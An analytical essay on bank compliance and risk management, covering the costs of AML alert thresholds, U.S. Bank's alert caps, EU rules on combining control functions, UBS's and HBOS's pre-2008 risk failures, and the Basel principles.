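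FinCEN (2026) acknowledged that its existing rules set no standard for how effective a program must be, and in April 2026 it proposed new rules. According to McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program*, minor deficiencies would not automatically make a program ineffective, and a bank that had set up its program properly would face enforcement only for a "significant or systemic failure" to maintain it. The Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule in July (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026). A bank still has to decide how hard to look for suspicious payments and therefore, in practice, how many it may miss.

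Suppose a bank handles a million payments a month, of which it should report 1,000 as suspicious. Software scores each payment from 0 to 100, and investigators check every payment that scores at or above a threshold. Each investigator costs $100,000 a year and can check 200 payments a month. For simplicity, assume that investigators recognize every suspicious payment they check.

| Threshold | Alerts a month | False alarms | Suspicious payments found | Suspicious payments missed | Investigators | Cost of each extra payment found |
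|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 600 | 10 | $210 |
| 80 | 6,000 | 5,300 | 700 | 300 | 30 | $560 |
| 70 | 20,000 | 19,100 | 900 | 100 | 100 | $2,900 |
| 50 | 60,000 | 59,020 | 980 | 20 | 300 | $21,000 |
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 999,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 | $2 million |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 takes 70 more investigators, who cost $7 million a year. They find 200 more suspicious payments a month, or 2,400 a year, so each extra payment costs about $2,900 to find. The last 20 suspicious payments a month cost about $2 million each to find, because investigators have to check 940,000 more payments. A sensible bank might choose 70, knowing that it will miss about 100 suspicious payments a month. It might also use a lower threshold for transfers to countries with active terrorist groups, and a higher one for salaries.

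Someone has to make this choice by judgment, weighing how much harm the missed payments would do and whether spending the same money elsewhere would prevent more crime.

### The alert caps at U.S. Bank

A bank does not know how many suspicious payments it misses, but it can estimate the number by checking a sample of payments that score just below the threshold. With the threshold at 80, a sample of 500 payments that scored between 70 and 79 would contain about seven suspicious ones, or 1.4 percent.

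U.S. Bank, one of the largest American banks, had capped the number of alerts its software produced, and its staff tested transactions that fell below the alert threshold. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes a November 2011 report by staff that an average of 50 percent of the transactions tested over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. According to the Department of Justice, the figure was as high as 80 percent in some tests.

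Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank instead stopped the tests in April 2012. FinCEN found that the bank had kept the caps because they let it employ fewer people. In 2012 the bank had more than $340 billion in assets and only 30 investigators. One employee noted that the number of alerts they worked on depended increasingly on "staffing levels".

Even the alerts that the software did produce often went unread, as at HSBC. A review of wire transfers in June 2013 found that more than 57,000 customers had triggered alerts and the bank had reviewed fewer than 100 of them. When U.S. Bank later reviewed part of the period, it found that suppressing alerts had kept it from reporting more than $318 million in suspicious activity. Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018) reports that the bank and its parent company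 faced $613 million in penalties from four authorities.

### Fines as a cost of business

Two banks could set their threshold at 80 for different reasons. One thinks better checks of new customers will prevent more crime, so it uses the $7 million it saves to pay for them. The other estimates that a threshold of 80 brings a 5 percent chance each year of a $100 million fine. That is an expected fine of $5 million a year, less than the $7 million that more investigators would cost, so the bank keeps the threshold at 80.

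The two banks have identical alert figures but would react differently to bad news. If half the payments in a sample taken from below the threshold turned out to be suspicious, the first bank would lower its threshold. The second might stop testing, because a record of what it had missed would help a prosecutor. If an investigator found a suspicious payment by a very profitable client, the first bank would report it, while the second would compare the client's fees with the expected fine.

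A rough calculation shows why this approach can be tempting. Hiring 100 more investigators at $100,000 a year from 2011 to 2014 would have cost U.S. Bank $40 million, compared with the $613 million in penalties, which also covered other failings. A bank that put its chance of paying such a penalty below about 6.5 percent would have expected to save money by not hiring the investigators.

If a bank treats fines as a business expense, regulators can impose larger ones. FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services, the Swiss bank's American brokerage, $14.5 million in 2018 and $125 million in August 2026. Morrison Foerster described the second fine as FinCEN's largest penalty on a broker-dealer under the Bank Secrecy Act. A second offense does not prove that the firm regarded the first fine as a business expense. Larger fines make that attitude more expensive, but a bank that complies only to avoid them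 will stop when it thinks it won't be caught.

### Missing a violation and choosing one

A compliance officer can reply that accepting imperfect detection is different from choosing to break the law. A bank with a threshold of 70 expects to miss about 100 suspicious payments a month, but it does not know which ones, and it would report any that it found. COSO made a similar distinction when it told boards to consider only violations they could not be sure of preventing.

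This reply works well for money laundering, where the law requires a reasonable program. It works less well for sanctions, because a US bank can be liable for a prohibited payment even if the bank did not know who was behind it. Screening software will sometimes fail to match a misspelled name, so a bank that makes millions of foreign payments can expect to break the law occasionally, however careful it is.

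Standard Chartered deals with this by stating that it has "no appetite" for breaches of the law while accepting that some will occur. It does not apply zero tolerance to fraud. The difference is reasonable because a bank that fails to stop a thief's card payment usually loses money without breaking the law itself. But "no appetite" cannot work as a limit the way $200 million does. If the limit were zero breaches, the bank would soon exceed it, and staff might hide small breaches to avoid blame. Zero tolerance for failing to report a breach would be more useful, because employees can meet that standard.

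U.S. Bank is a harder case. Its own tests had shown that it was missing a great many suspicious payments, and it stopped looking, though it could have found them at modest cost. But it did not know which payments they were, so on a narrow reading it only tolerated imperfect detection. American law still treats this as more than an honest mistake, because in civil cases under the Bank Secrecy Act a "willful" violation includes reckless disregard and willful blindness. FinCEN did not have to prove that anyone knew the conduct was illegal. The compliance officer's reply therefore holds only for a bank that sets its threshold in good faith and acts on what it learns.

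### What a bank may trade

The Federal Reserve's argument holds in a narrower form. A bank can move $50 million of its loss limit from the bond desk to the currency desk, but it cannot let the currency desk pay two sanctioned companies because the mortgage business paid none. Compliance officers may move investigators from safe customers to risky ones and weigh the cost of more checks against the crime those checks would find, but they may not weigh a violation they know about against the profit from it.

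The same restriction applies to lending once it reaches a legal limit. A bank can set its own limit on lending to a single client at 15 percent of its core capital and raise it to 20 percent for a good enough return, but it cannot exceed the legal cap of 25 percent for any return. Compliance and risk management both need judgment, but the bank may accept more risk in exchange for more profit only below a legal limit.

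This is a good reason to give someone the authority to refuse a violation, however profitable, but a weaker reason to put that person in a separate department. At Standard Chartered, for example, the staff who oversee compliance risk report to the chief risk officer, and the bank still rules out any appetite for breaches.

Staff who spend their days weighing risk against return might come to think about the law in the same way. U.S. Bank is not a clear example of this. Its chief compliance officer, Michael LaFontaine, also served as deputy risk officer (Willkie 2020), but the caps were in place before he took the second title, and a compliance chief with no risk management duties could have felt the same pressure to save on staff.

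## Separate functions in European Union law

European Union law requires both compliance and risk management to be independent of the business, but it has never fully separated them from each other. A small European bank may put one person in charge of both functions, as long as that person does not also run internal audit. This goes further than the arrangement at U.S. Bank, where the chief compliance officer also held a post in risk management.

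### Investment firms

The Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID) of 2004 regulated firms that advise on investments, manage clients' portfolios or trade securities, including banks that offer these services. The detailed duties appeared in the European Commission's *Commission Directive 2006/73/EC* (2006), which member states had to write into their own law. Since January 2018 firms have instead followed the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016), which applies directly in every member state. The two texts treat the control functions in much the same way:

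| Function | Must every firm have one? | Independence | Main additions in the later regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Yes | Must operate independently | Monitoring based on an assessment of compliance risk, oversight of complaints handling, direct warnings to the board, and a compliance officer whom the board appoints and replaces |
| Risk management | Only where appropriate and proportionate | Must operate independently | Almost none |
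| Internal audit | Only where appropriate and proportionate | Must be separate from the firm's other functions and activities | Almost none |

Whether a firm needs a risk management or audit function depends on the nature, scale and complexity of its business, and on the services it offers. A firm without an independent risk management function still needs risk policies, and must be able to show that they work.

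A five-person investment advice firm that holds no client money and does not trade on its own account cannot lose much on the markets, but its clients could lose their savings on bad advice. This is probably why the Commission made compliance compulsory and risk management conditional, since MiFID exists largely to protect investors.

Small firms also get some relief from the compliance rules. Normally, compliance staff may not provide the services they monitor, and their pay must not compromise their objectivity. A firm is exempt from either condition if it shows that the condition would be disproportionate and its compliance function is still effective. In a firm with five advisers, one of them could then check the firm's advice, including some of their own.

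Only internal audit had to be "separate and independent from the other functions". The European Commission accepted in the preamble to the 2006 directive that one person could perform both compliance and risk management without necessarily compromising either. MiFID therefore required an independent compliance function but not a separate person to run it.

### Banks

After the financial crisis, the European Parliament and Council adopted *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013), usually called the Capital Requirements Directive. Its Article 76 required banks to have a risk management function that was independent of the business and had enough authority, resources and access to the board. Risk managers had to identify, measure and report all material risks, and take part in the bank's risk strategy and every material decision about risk. Where necessary, they could warn the board's non-executive members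 without going through senior management.

The head of risk management had to be an independent senior manager, whom the bank could not remove without the board's prior approval. Article 76 made these duties subject to the proportionality test in the 2006 MiFID directive.

Article 76 did not mention compliance. A bank that sold investments needed a compliance function under MiFID, and guidelines called for one that covered the whole bank. But Article 76 protected the head of risk from dismissal, and the directive did not give the head of compliance the same protection. If both objected to the same profitable loan, the chief executive could have found it easier to remove the head of compliance.

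The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2024/1619* (2024), known as CRD VI, largely closed this gap. Member states had until January 10, 2026 to put it into national law, and most of the new rules were to apply from the following day. CRD VI groups risk management, compliance and internal audit together as "internal control functions" and extends several protections to all three:

- Each function must be independent of the business and have enough authority and resources.
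- Each can take its concerns directly to the non-executive side of the board.
- The heads must be independent senior managers with distinct responsibilities.
- A bank needs the board's prior approval to remove any of them.

According to Clifford Chance's *CRD6* (2024), the directive before CRD VI provided no framework for assessing whether people in key posts below the board were suitable. CRD VI now requires banks to assess the heads of their control functions, and in certain large banks supervisors must assess them too.

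The requirement for "distinct responsibilities" is the closest EU law comes to demanding a different person for each function. But if a bank's activities do not justify separate appointments, CRD VI allows one senior person to be responsible for compliance and risk management, provided there is no conflict of interest and the person has the right skills and enough time for both. Internal audit may not be combined with any other function.

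### The European Banking Authority's guidelines

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, explains how banks should apply these rules in its *Guidelines on internal governance under CRD*. Banks and national supervisors must make every effort to follow the guidelines. A supervisor that does not intend to comply has to tell the EBA why.

The 2021 version of the EBA's guidelines on internal governance, which was still in force in August 2026, allows a bank to combine risk management and compliance if this is proportionate. If a full-time head of compliance would be excessive, the bank may give the role to the head of risk or another senior person, such as the head of the legal department, provided that the roles do not conflict. The EBA set no size limit but listed criteria such as balance sheet size, the countries where the bank operates and the complexity of its products. This lets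 supervisors consider what a bank does, but a growing bank cannot easily tell when it must appoint a separate head of compliance.

The ban on combining compliance or risk management with internal audit is much firmer because auditors have to review both. Suppose a compliance officer decides that checking 50 sales files a year is enough. If the same person also heads internal audit, nobody independent will review that decision. A small bank can avoid this by hiring an outside firm to do its audit work.

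The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the supervision of securities markets, is slightly more flexible. In its *Guidelines on MiFID II compliance function requirements*, it says investment firms should generally keep compliance and internal audit apart. It accepts that one person may have to do both in a firm of only two people, though a bank would hardly ever be that small.

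The EBA also explains how banks should approve new products. The board approves a policy that states what counts as a new product and how the bank decides whether to launch it. Risk managers assess what could go wrong in various scenarios and whether the bank could manage it. Compliance officers check the product against current law and known upcoming changes. Both functions must be involved in the approval, but the EBA does not give either one a veto. A bank may let its head of risk veto decisions made below board level, but should then specify how the business can appeal.

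In August 2025 the EBA (2025) published a draft revision to reflect CRD VI. Under the draft, a bank would give every board member, senior manager and holder of a key post a written statement of duties, and draw up a map of how these duties fit together. This would make it harder for someone with two control jobs to be vague about which one they were doing.

The EBF, which represents European banks, warned that banks might produce documents to satisfy "supervisory checklists" instead of adapting their governance to their own business. The ABBL, Luxembourg's bankers' association, asked the EBA to review its whole description of the compliance function. It also asked when an executive board member could head a control function without breaching the segregation of duties. The 2021 guidelines allowed this if the executive had no other responsibilities that compromised the function's independence,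 which is difficult for a bank with two or three executives.

The EBA (2026) published the final revision in the fall of 2026 and said it would make the guidelines simpler and more proportionate. However, the guidelines could not let small banks combine audit with another function, because CRD VI forbids this.

### What supervisors have found

The European Central Bank (ECB), which has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks since 2014, has repeatedly reported serious weaknesses in control functions after on-site inspections. Some functions lacked status within the bank, some had too few staff, and some did not cover all the activities they should have. These problems can occur even in a bank that has every function the law requires.

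In its 2025 *Consultation Paper on draft amended Guidelines on internal governance*, the EBA said that the financial crisis and later supervision had revealed "weak or superficial" governance. It added that attention had recently shifted toward misconduct, including failures to prevent money laundering. According to Gleiss Lutz's *The EBA publishes draft guidelines on internal governance for consultation*, the EBA's draft was broadly in line with the ECB's July 2024 draft guide to governance and risk culture.

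The inspections do not show how common these weaknesses are, because supervisors tend to inspect banks where they expect to find problems. They are also poor evidence on whether one person can do both jobs, since the largest banks the ECB supervises have separate heads of risk and compliance. National authorities supervise most of the small banks for which the exception exists.

### A small bank with one officer

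Suppose a savings bank has 70 employees, €600 million in assets and €45 million in capital. It takes deposits and lends to local households and shops. One officer heads both risk management and compliance, and an outside firm does the internal audit.

The first difficulty is time. The officer works 220 days a year, and the two jobs might require the following:

| Task | Function | Days a year |
|---|---|---|
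| Reviewing large loans before approval | Risk management | 60 |
| Risk reports and stress tests | Risk management | 60 |
| Testing sales and following up complaints | Compliance | 45 |
| Checks for money laundering | Compliance | 50 |
| Advice and training | Compliance | 40 |

The total is 255 days, so the officer is 35 days short. The officer will probably cut the sales tests because nobody is waiting for them, while bankers are waiting for loan decisions and the board expects its risk reports on fixed dates. To meet CRD VI's condition on time, the bank would have to hire an assistant or pay an outside firm to do some of the work.

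Hiring a second senior officer might cost the bank €120,000 a year, or 4 percent of its profit if it earns €3 million. The bank could avoid the expense by making the head of loan administration a part-time compliance officer. Compliance and risk management would then have different heads, but the compliance officer would be checking files their own staff had prepared. A single officer with no business duties is the better choice for this bank, because separating the functions cheaply would make compliance less independent of the business.

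The choice becomes harder if the bank starts selling investments. Suppose it wants to raise €10 million by selling its own subordinated bonds to its depositors. If the bank fails, holders of these bonds are repaid only after depositors and ordinary creditors, so the bonds count toward its capital. The bank would pay 5 percent on the bonds, compared with 1.5 percent on deposits.

As head of risk, the officer has a good reason to support the sale, which would raise the amount available to absorb losses from €45 million to €55 million. As head of compliance, the same officer has to consider the customers. Someone who moves €10,000 from an insured deposit into the bonds would earn an extra €350 a year but could lose the whole €10,000. In November 2015 the rescue of four small Italian banks wiped out subordinated bonds that the banks had sold to thousands of ordinary customers. EU law has since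 restricted such sales but not banned them.

With two officers, the board might hear one argue for the bonds and the other against selling them to retirees. A single officer might settle the question alone and give the board only the conclusion. It is debatable whether this is the kind of conflict of interest that CRD VI forbids, since the officer gains nothing personally from either answer. The board could ask for separate written opinions on the bank's safety and the customers' safety, but the same person would still write both.

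A supervisor could therefore reasonably accept one officer for both functions while the bank only takes deposits and makes simple loans, and ask for a second before it sells bonds to its own customers, even if its balance sheet has not grown. The Basel Committee's 2015 ban on chief risk officers holding certain other posts would not settle whether one officer may hold both roles, since it is mainly meant to keep chief risk officers out of the business and internal audit.

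## Why risk functions did not restrain banks before 2008

Most large banks already had a risk management function when the financial crisis began in 2007. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) studied 72 large American bank holding companies and found that 40 percent had a chief risk officer (CRO) or an equivalent in 1994, and all of them did by 2008. Supervisors and researchers have given several explanations for why risk functions did so little to prevent the losses. Risk managers may have relied on bad models, lacked a complete view of the bank's positions, or seen the danger but failed to persuade others at the bank. Some banks may also have understood the risk, accepted it and been unlucky.

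### How UBS missed its largest exposure

The Swiss bank UBS suffered its largest losses on collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). Banks pooled thousands of subprime mortgages and sold bonds to be repaid from the borrowers' payments. The lower-ranking bonds took losses first. A CDO pooled such bonds from many sets of mortgages and ranked its own investors in the same way. Its top rank, called super senior, had the highest credit rating, AAA, because other investors would bear roughly the first 40 or 50 percent of the losses.

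Take an invented CDO that holds only BBB-rated bonds. Each bond absorbs the losses on its mortgages between 4 and 7 percent, and the super senior investors bear the CDO's losses above 40 percent. If all the mortgage pools do equally badly, the losses are:

| Loss on the mortgages | Loss on the BBB bonds | Loss for super senior investors |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | None | None |
| 5.2% | 40% | None |
| 6.1% | 70% | 50% |
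| 7% | 100% | 100% |

An increase of less than two percentage points in mortgage losses takes the super senior investors from losing nothing to losing everything. AAA-rated companies in different industries would rarely fail together, but mortgage pools could if house prices fell across the country.

UBS created CDOs and kept much of the super senior part, which paid too little interest to attract buyers. The bank held about $50 billion of these super senior investments when the crisis began. In April 2008 it published a report for shareholders on its losses. UBS had written down $18.7 billion on subprime investments in 2007 and another $19 billion in the first quarter of 2008, according to Risk.net's *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) put the total by mid-2008 at about $42.8 billion, including $21.7 billion from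 super senior CDOs.

UBS had bought protection against losses on many of these CDOs, and its models then treated them as adding nothing to value at risk (VaR). Senior managers received reports that left out any position the bank considered fully hedged. But some of the hedges covered losses only up to 2 to 4 percent of the position. If UBS held $1 billion of CDOs with 3 percent protection and they fell in value by 30 percent, it would lose

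$300 million − $30 million = $270 million

on a position that did not appear in the reports. UBS also bought protection from specialist insurers, but overlooked that a fall in the value of CDOs would weaken these insurers just when the bank needed them to pay.

The risk models relied on past prices, and the prices of AAA-rated mortgage securities had barely moved. Stulz (2008), in *Risk Management Failures*, notes that UBS never lost more than its daily value-at-risk (VaR) in 2006 but did so 29 times in 2007. With an accurate model, losses should exceed a 99 percent VaR on two or three days a year. A simple cap on the face value of UBS's CDOs would have limited its losses even if the models were wrong, but most of its businesses had no such cap.

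The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that UBS's risk managers had recognized the danger and ignored it. The bank's behavior supports this finding. UBS added more super senior CDOs in the second quarter of 2007, while its executives had repeatedly refused to approve loans to heavily indebted companies. Its limits restrained bankers when the danger appeared in the figures. The limits may also have steered money toward CDOs, which seemed to use almost none of the bank's risk appetite.

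There is some reason to doubt that ignorance was the whole explanation. The Commission relied partly on the bank's own inquiry and acknowledged that supervisors had also missed the danger, so a finding of ignorance was convenient for both the bank and its supervisors. According to AFP's *UBS explains huge subprime losses* (2008), the bank faulted its market risk staff for not sufficiently challenging the CDO traders. Internal auditors had also told a group risk committee that AAA-rated CDOs could lose value suddenly. The committee asked for an analysis of the investment bank's positions but received the results only after the crisis had begun.

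### Exposures that nobody added up

Several parts of UBS held securities backed by American mortgages and consumer loans. These parts included the CDO desk, an in-house hedge fund business, and the unit that was supposed to invest the group's spare cash in assets that were easy to sell. Senior managers had no concise overview of the group's total holdings of these securities.

Other banks had the same problem as UBS. In *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), the Senior Supervisors Group, with members from five countries, compared 11 large banks and securities firms. At the firms that did better, senior managers, business heads and control staff shared what they knew. These firms also valued CDOs themselves instead of trusting the ratings. Some identified the danger as early as mid-2006 and had up to a year to sell or hedge while this was still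 fairly cheap. At the firms that did worse, individual businesses made some growth and hedging decisions in isolation, and several firms found that their total subprime exposure was larger than they had first thought.

The supervisors already knew which firms had lost money, and discussions at a successful firm are easy to describe as "robust". They also finished their review before the worst of the crisis. Their comparison therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that some firms lost less because they shared information.

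There is better evidence that many banks could not add up their exposures quickly. In late 2008 the Senior Supervisors Group asked 20 firms to rate themselves against recommendations that industry groups and regulators had published that year. Only seven said they fully met the recommendations on identifying concentrations of risk, according to the group's *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009). Mergers had left many banks with computer systems that did not work together. One firm could total its exposure to a single large trading partner within a day, but at times in the fall of 2008 it needed totals for a dozen or more.

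Banks sometimes chose to leave their systems fragmented. Stulz describes a group of derivatives traders at Union Bank of Switzerland in the 1990s who used different computers from everyone else. Including them in the bank's risk system would have meant replacing their computers, and the bank's leaders decided not to disrupt such a profitable group. The traders soon made large losses, which contributed to the merger that created today's UBS.

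### Paul Moore's warnings at HBOS

The leaders of Union Bank of Switzerland thought its traders' profits mattered more than a complete risk report. The Senior Supervisors Group found the same attitude across the industry, where the people who brought in revenue clearly had more influence than those who controlled risk. Several senior managers admitted that their firms had taken risks their boards did not know about.

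The usual example of an ignored warning is HBOS, a British bank that needed billions from the government in 2008 and then became part of Lloyds. Paul Moore, its former head of group regulatory risk, told a parliamentary committee in February 2009 that he had warned the board to slow down. He compares himself to a man in a rowing boat trying to slow an oil tanker in StrategicRISK's *A senior risk officer warned that the bank was moving too fast*.

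Moore maintains that the chief executive, James Crosby, fired him in November 2004 because of his warnings. Crosby denied the allegations, though he resigned as deputy chairman of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), Britain's financial regulator, after Moore made them public. Property Week reported that two other former leaders of HBOS also rejected Moore's claims. According to Insurance Times' *HBOS whistleblower claims Treasury evidence withheld*, the FSA responded that it and the accounting firm KPMG had investigated and found HBOS's changes appropriate. The FSA was not a neutral judge, since it had supervised HBOS.

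Even if Moore, the most famous ignored risk manager of the crisis, is right about why he lost his job, he was in effect a head of compliance, not quite a risk manager who foresaw the crash. According to Risk.net's *Crosby resigns from FSA following HBOS allegations*, he oversaw whether executives complied with the FSA's rules, and he reported to the chief financial officer. Moore told The Herald that he held two posts the regulator required, one for compliance and one for reporting money laundering. Much of his evidence concerned a sales culture that, according to Property Week, he blamed for the sale of bond funds and credit insurance to customers who did not understand or need them. A parliamentary commission found in 2013 that HBOS had lost most heavily in a different business, lending to companies.

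The British government asked David Walker, a former banker, to review the governance of banks. In 2009 he recommended giving chief risk officers (CROs) more independence, but he thought boards had failed more because of how their members behaved than because of how banks had organized them. If he was right, a bank could change who its CRO reported to and still ignore the CRO.

A risk manager's standing matters most when there is little data. Stulz points out that nobody had records of a housing downturn with so many subprime securities outstanding, so any estimate was partly opinion. If the bank's property experts thought a crash unlikely, executives had little reason to pay for an expensive stress test at a risk manager's request. Weak models therefore made it easier for the business lines to prevail over risk managers.

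### Whether a large loss proves a failure

A bank can lose a great deal of money even if its risk managers do everything right. Stulz's example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that lost more than 70 percent of its capital in 1998. Suppose its managers had correctly calculated that they had a 99 percent chance of earning 25 percent and a 1 percent chance of losing 70 percent. Their expected return was

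99% × 25% − 1% × 70% = 24.05%.

A bet can be an excellent investment even if it turns out badly. Risk managers should measure and report the odds, but the board and top managers decide whether to take the bet. This is close to Chandler's reasoning when he dismissed the claims against Citigroup's directors.

If the true chance of the large loss was 25 percent, the expected return was only 1.25 percent and the risk managers had made a terrible mistake. The loss is some evidence that they had, so Stulz goes a little too far when he argues that we can learn nothing about this from the loss alone. The loss is 25 times as likely if the model was wrong, so someone who had considered the two possibilities equally likely should now be about 96 percent sure that it was wrong. But someone who had been 99 percent confident in the model should still be about 80 percent confident in it. Judging risk management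 after a loss therefore usually requires checking what people knew at the time.

Stulz lists six kinds of risk management failure: measuring known risks badly, leaving risks out, not telling top managers about risks, not monitoring them, not managing them, and using the wrong measures. UBS failed in at least the first three ways. Stulz quotes the bank's admission that its reports on subprime exposure were too complex, out of date or sent to the wrong people.

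Stulz's objection applies better to the firms that, according to the Senior Supervisors Group, recognized the additional risks and accepted them. Better measurement would not have helped these firms, though a chief risk officer with the power to refuse those risks might have. Stulz also judges such decisions by their value to shareholders, who do not bear all of a bank's losses.

Luck does not easily explain which banks did worst. A study by Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, cited by Ellul and Yerramilli, found that the financial institutions with the worst results in the Russian crisis of 1998 were also among the worst performers in 2007 and 2008.

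### Banks with stronger risk functions

If risk managers can restrain a bank, banks with stronger risk functions should have done better in the crisis. Ellul and Yerramilli scored the 72 bank holding companies on six points:

- whether the bank had a CRO
- whether the CRO was an executive officer
- whether the CRO was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's
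- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

They compared the scores with each bank's tail risk, which they defined as the average fall in its share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7 percent.

Banks that scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis had about 11 percent less tail risk in 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, the reduction was between 5 and 13 percent, depending on the method. Even the largest reduction means an average fall of 4.1 percent on bad days instead of 4.7 percent, which is too small a difference to have saved a bank with UBS's positions. Banks with higher scores also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during the crisis. They seemed to own fewer risky mortgage securities too, but this result disappeared once Ellul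 and Yerramilli allowed for the large holdings of the biggest banks.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied a sample of up to 372 American banks in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. Banks whose chief risk officer (CRO) reported directly to the board had better share returns and returns on equity during the crisis than those whose CRO reported to the chief executive. Standard measures of good governance mostly did not predict better results.

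Neither study can show that a strong CRO caused a bank to do better. A cautious board might both avoid risky business and give its CRO a high rank, in which case the rank would reflect the bank's caution rather than cause it. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by comparing each bank with itself over time. They also predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions after 1998. The link held in both tests, but the second assumes that nothing else about banks of that size affected their later risk. Ellul and Yerramilli accept that both explanations probably matter. They also found that the banks hit hardest in 1998 did not strengthen their risk functions more than others did, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change.

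In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), the sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin studied 157 large American banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that those with a chief risk officer (CRO) expanded their use of new and risky derivatives. They suggested that CROs promoted these products to raise shareholders' returns, and that traders policed themselves less once someone else was responsible for risk. This may be compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's more favorable findings, since they mostly measured how senior the CRO was and how closely the board oversaw risk. A CRO with little authority could reassure people at the bank without limiting the risks they took.

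### Risk management as rule-following

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Risk Management of Nothing* (2009) that risk managers had adopted the habits of auditors. They had to show that a process existed and that people had followed it, so they concentrated on what they could document and defend later. This protected them from blame but did not help them imagine how trouble at one bank might spread to others. If Power is right, much of risk management had turned into a kind of compliance before the crisis.

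Some of the evidence from the crisis supports him. UBS's systems produced a lot of information but no early warning, and its control staff, under pressure from impatient traders, tended to do their checks as quickly and sparingly as possible. When the 20 firms rated themselves in early 2009, a few months after governments had rescued much of the industry, all of them said they were fully in line with the recommendations on internal coordination and communication. Sixteen said the same about the role of the CRO. The Senior Supervisors Group thought the ratings were too positive overall.

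One argument for formal procedures is that managers judge risk poorly without them. *Risk Management the Revealing Hand* makes this case, citing biases that lead organizations to overlook important risks and underestimate the ones they identify. The firms that did better in 2007 also had more rigorous procedures for valuing complex securities.

UBS approved some of its CDO hedges one transaction at a time, often after it already owned the CDOs. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission thought that reviewing the whole activity as a new business might have led to a cap on its size. A risk manager who insisted on that review might have saved the bank billions.

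### What compliance officers could have caught

Compliance officers had little reason to object to the investments that hurt UBS most. A bank could lawfully hold AAA-rated CDOs, and international capital rules required very little capital against them. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission even regarded the lack of a limit on the size of UBS's balance sheet as a legitimate business judgment.

But the Commission also found that UBS had violated the Swiss requirement of proper business conduct by failing to assess and limit its CDO positions. A compliance officer in 2006 could have discovered this violation only by realizing that the risk managers' figures were wrong.

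Compliance officers had a better chance of stopping misconduct in how banks sold products. They could have acted on the sales practices that Moore described at HBOS, or on what banks told investors about mortgage securities. In 2023 UBS agreed to pay $1.435 billion to settle a US government case over mortgage securities it had sold in 2006 and 2007. The government alleged that UBS's own checks had shown that many of the underlying loans did not meet the lenders' standards, and that UBS had misled investors about them.

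The settlement was about 3 percent of UBS's write-downs, so preventing the alleged misconduct would not have prevented most of the losses. But the checks on the loans could also have helped risk managers, because the Commission found that UBS's risk systems had too little information on the quality of the mortgages behind its securities. A compliance officer who questioned what the bank was telling investors about those mortgages might have given the risk managers a reason to doubt the AAA ratings.

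## The separate risk function in the 2015 Basel principles and US rules

After the financial crisis, supervisors tried to give risk managers more influence. They wanted the chief risk officer (CRO) to report directly to the board, and they made it harder for a chief executive to dismiss the CRO. The Basel Committee gave the head of compliance similar but slightly weaker protections. US rules for large banks mostly treated compliance as one of the risks that a bank's risk framework must cover. Since 2025, US regulators have begun to loosen their requirements, arguing that examiners had focused too much on banks' procedures and too little on whether the banks could lose money.

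### Risk management and compliance in the Basel principles

The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) replaced guidance from 2010. Principle 6 covers risk management and Principle 9 covers compliance. The Committee reworded both in its 2026 draft but did not mean to change the policy. The two compare as follows:

| | Risk management (Principle 6) | Compliance (Principle 9) |
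|---|---|---|
| Scope | All material risks, including emerging ones | Applicable laws, regulations and internal policies |
| Main tasks | Measure risks, develop limits, watch for breaches, challenge risky decisions | Advise the board and managers, educate staff, write guidance |
| Reporting line | The CRO reports directly to the board or its risk committee, and can meet them without executives present | The function reports directly to the board "as appropriate" |
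| Removal of the head | The board approves it, and the bank discloses it publicly and discusses the reasons with its supervisor | No provision |
| Pay and budget | The board or its risk committee approves the CRO's | No provision |
| Second post | The CRO should not hold another senior post or run a business | The head of compliance should not hold a second post |

The difference in scope matters most when a danger is new. Under the 2015 wording, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Principle 6* (2015), risk managers have to identify "material individual, aggregate and emerging risks". Suppose a bank takes most of its deposits from technology start-ups whose accounts hold far more than the government insures. If they all hear the same rumor, they could withdraw their money within a day. A compliance officer may find no rule against relying on such customers, but a risk manager should still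 notice the danger and raise it with executives who like the cheap funding.

The Basel Committee also lets risk managers direct a business to reduce or hedge a risk in some cases. It gives compliance officers no similar power, yet it makes them responsible for "ensuring that the bank operates with integrity" and within the law, according to Better Regulation's *Principle 9* (2015). "Ensuring" is stronger than the Committee's language in 2005, when it wanted compliance officers to help senior managers. The Committee probably chose the word loosely, because an officer who cannot stop a transaction cannot ensure that it is legal, and the same principle holds the board and management accountable for compliance.

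Public disclosure protects a chief risk officer because investors and depositors can ask why the bank removed the officer. The Basel Committee wants the same disclosure when a bank removes its head of internal audit. In its 2005 paper on compliance, the Committee asked banks only to tell their supervisor when they remove the head of compliance. Principle 6 would therefore probably not have required HBOS to announce the dismissal of Paul Moore, who was in effect its head of compliance.

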